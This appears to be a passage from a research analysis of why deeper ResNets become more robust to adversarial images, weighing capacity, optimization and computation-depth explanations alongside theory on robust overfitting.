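A larger network might fit adversarial images better than a smaller one for three reasons. The first is capacity, if the smaller network can't represent a function that fits the images. The second is optimization, if the smaller network can represent such a function but training fails to find it, and a larger network makes the search easier. The third is the number of steps of computation. Some functions may need many operations in sequence, each using the result of the one before, and extra channels in the same layer can't easily replace those steps.

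These explanations predict different results for robust training accuracy, the share of training images that a network still classifies correctly under attack:

| Explanation | ResNet-152 with a better training recipe | ResNet-638 | A wide ResNet-152 with as many parameters as ResNet-638 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little capacity | Training accuracy stays low | Higher training accuracy | About as high as ResNet-638 |
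| Harder optimization | Training accuracy rises | Higher training accuracy | As high as ResNet-638 or higher |
| Too few steps of computation | Training accuracy stays low | Higher training accuracy | Clearly lower than ResNet-638 |

All three predict that ResNet-638 fits its training images better than ResNet-152 does. If it didn't, all three would be wrong about the cause of the gain, and the deeper network would be generalizing better from the same fit.

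The optimization explanation's prediction about width comes from theory. Gao and colleagues proved that adversarial training reaches nearly the lowest robust training loss available near the starting weights if the network is wide enough. Zhang, Plevrakis and colleagues (2020), in *Over-parameterized Adversarial Training*, proved that a width polynomial in the input dimension is enough to reach a low robust training loss, whereas earlier guarantees needed an exponential width. In the theorem of Gao and colleagues, the required width grows with the sixteenth power of the number of layers, so doubling the depth multiplies it by 65,536. They acknowledged that depth can only worsen their bound. The bound is a sufficient condition, and probably a very loose one, but it gives no reason to expect adding layers to make adversarial training easier.

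Experiments on shallower networks give some support to the optimization explanation. Using smooth activations in ResNet-50, which adds no parameters, improved its robustness more than tripling its number of blocks did, so size can't have been the only thing limiting it. This result doesn't show whether optimization was also the problem at 152 layers.

Liu, Dong and colleagues found that ResNet-152 was clearly more robust than a wide ResNet-50 of similar size, which supports the explanation based on steps of computation. But they measured this on test images, and both networks were much smaller than ResNet-638. In the sweeps at a fixed number of parameters, the gain from depth had nearly stopped by 83 layers, which makes it harder to believe that robustness needs hundreds of steps.

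Distillation, in which a small network learns to copy the outputs of a large one, would be another useful test. If a ResNet-152 learned to match ResNet-638 on both clean and attacked images, that would show that 152 layers provide enough capacity and enough steps, and that ordinary adversarial training had failed to find the right weights. A failed attempt would be harder to interpret, because distillation can also go wrong in optimization. Bubeck and Sellke proved that distillation can't get around their law by more than a logarithmic factor, so if the number of parameters is the limit, a better teacher shouldn't remove it.

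### Training accuracy and robust overfitting

The robust training loss can keep falling while robustness on test images gets worse, a problem called robust overfitting. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) attributes this observation to Rice, Wong and Kolter's 2020 paper on overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning.

Their own analysis shows how a gap between training and test performance can arise. Let σ² be the noise in the labels, R the average squared error on clean training data, L the Lipschitz constant and ρ the size of the perturbation. They prove that

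$$\text{robust test error} - \text{robust training error} \;\geq\; \sigma^2 - \big(\sqrt{R} + L\rho\big)^2$$

The gap is at least 0.21 when a network fits the training labels perfectly, σ² is 0.25 and Lρ is 0.2. A smooth network that memorizes noisy labels will therefore look much more robust on its training data than on new data. Bubeck and Sellke noted that stopping training at the noise level would avoid their law's conclusion, and cited experiments by Rice and colleagues as confirmation that early stopping helps.

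Robust overfitting could distort the depth series in either direction, and Xie and Yuille didn't report how robust accuracy changed during training. If ResNet-152's robust accuracy peaked before training ended, early stopping would have raised its score and reduced the measured gain from depth. Early stopping would have increased that gain if the larger networks overfitted more.

*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) bounds how much an attack adds to a standard measure of a network's ability to fit random noise, and the bound depends on neither depth nor width. Some older bounds on generalization under attack grow with both, which might suggest that deeper networks overfit more, but Chu's result shows that this growth isn't inevitable. In his classification experiments, the added amount didn't grow sharply with depth or width. This fits the steady rise in test accuracy up to 638 layers, but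 a bound of this kind can't show that greater depth improves generalization.

The evidence from other adversarially trained networks is mixed. Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network fitted its training images almost perfectly, so poor fit was not its main limit. On ImageNet, Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-T still improved with much longer training, so overfitting had not cancelled the benefit of the extra training. ResNet-152 was trained with a larger perturbation budget and a different recipe, and could resemble either case.

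Robust training accuracy would show which. If the original weights still exist, running the same PGD attack on a sample of training images would be enough to measure it at all five depths, without new training runs.
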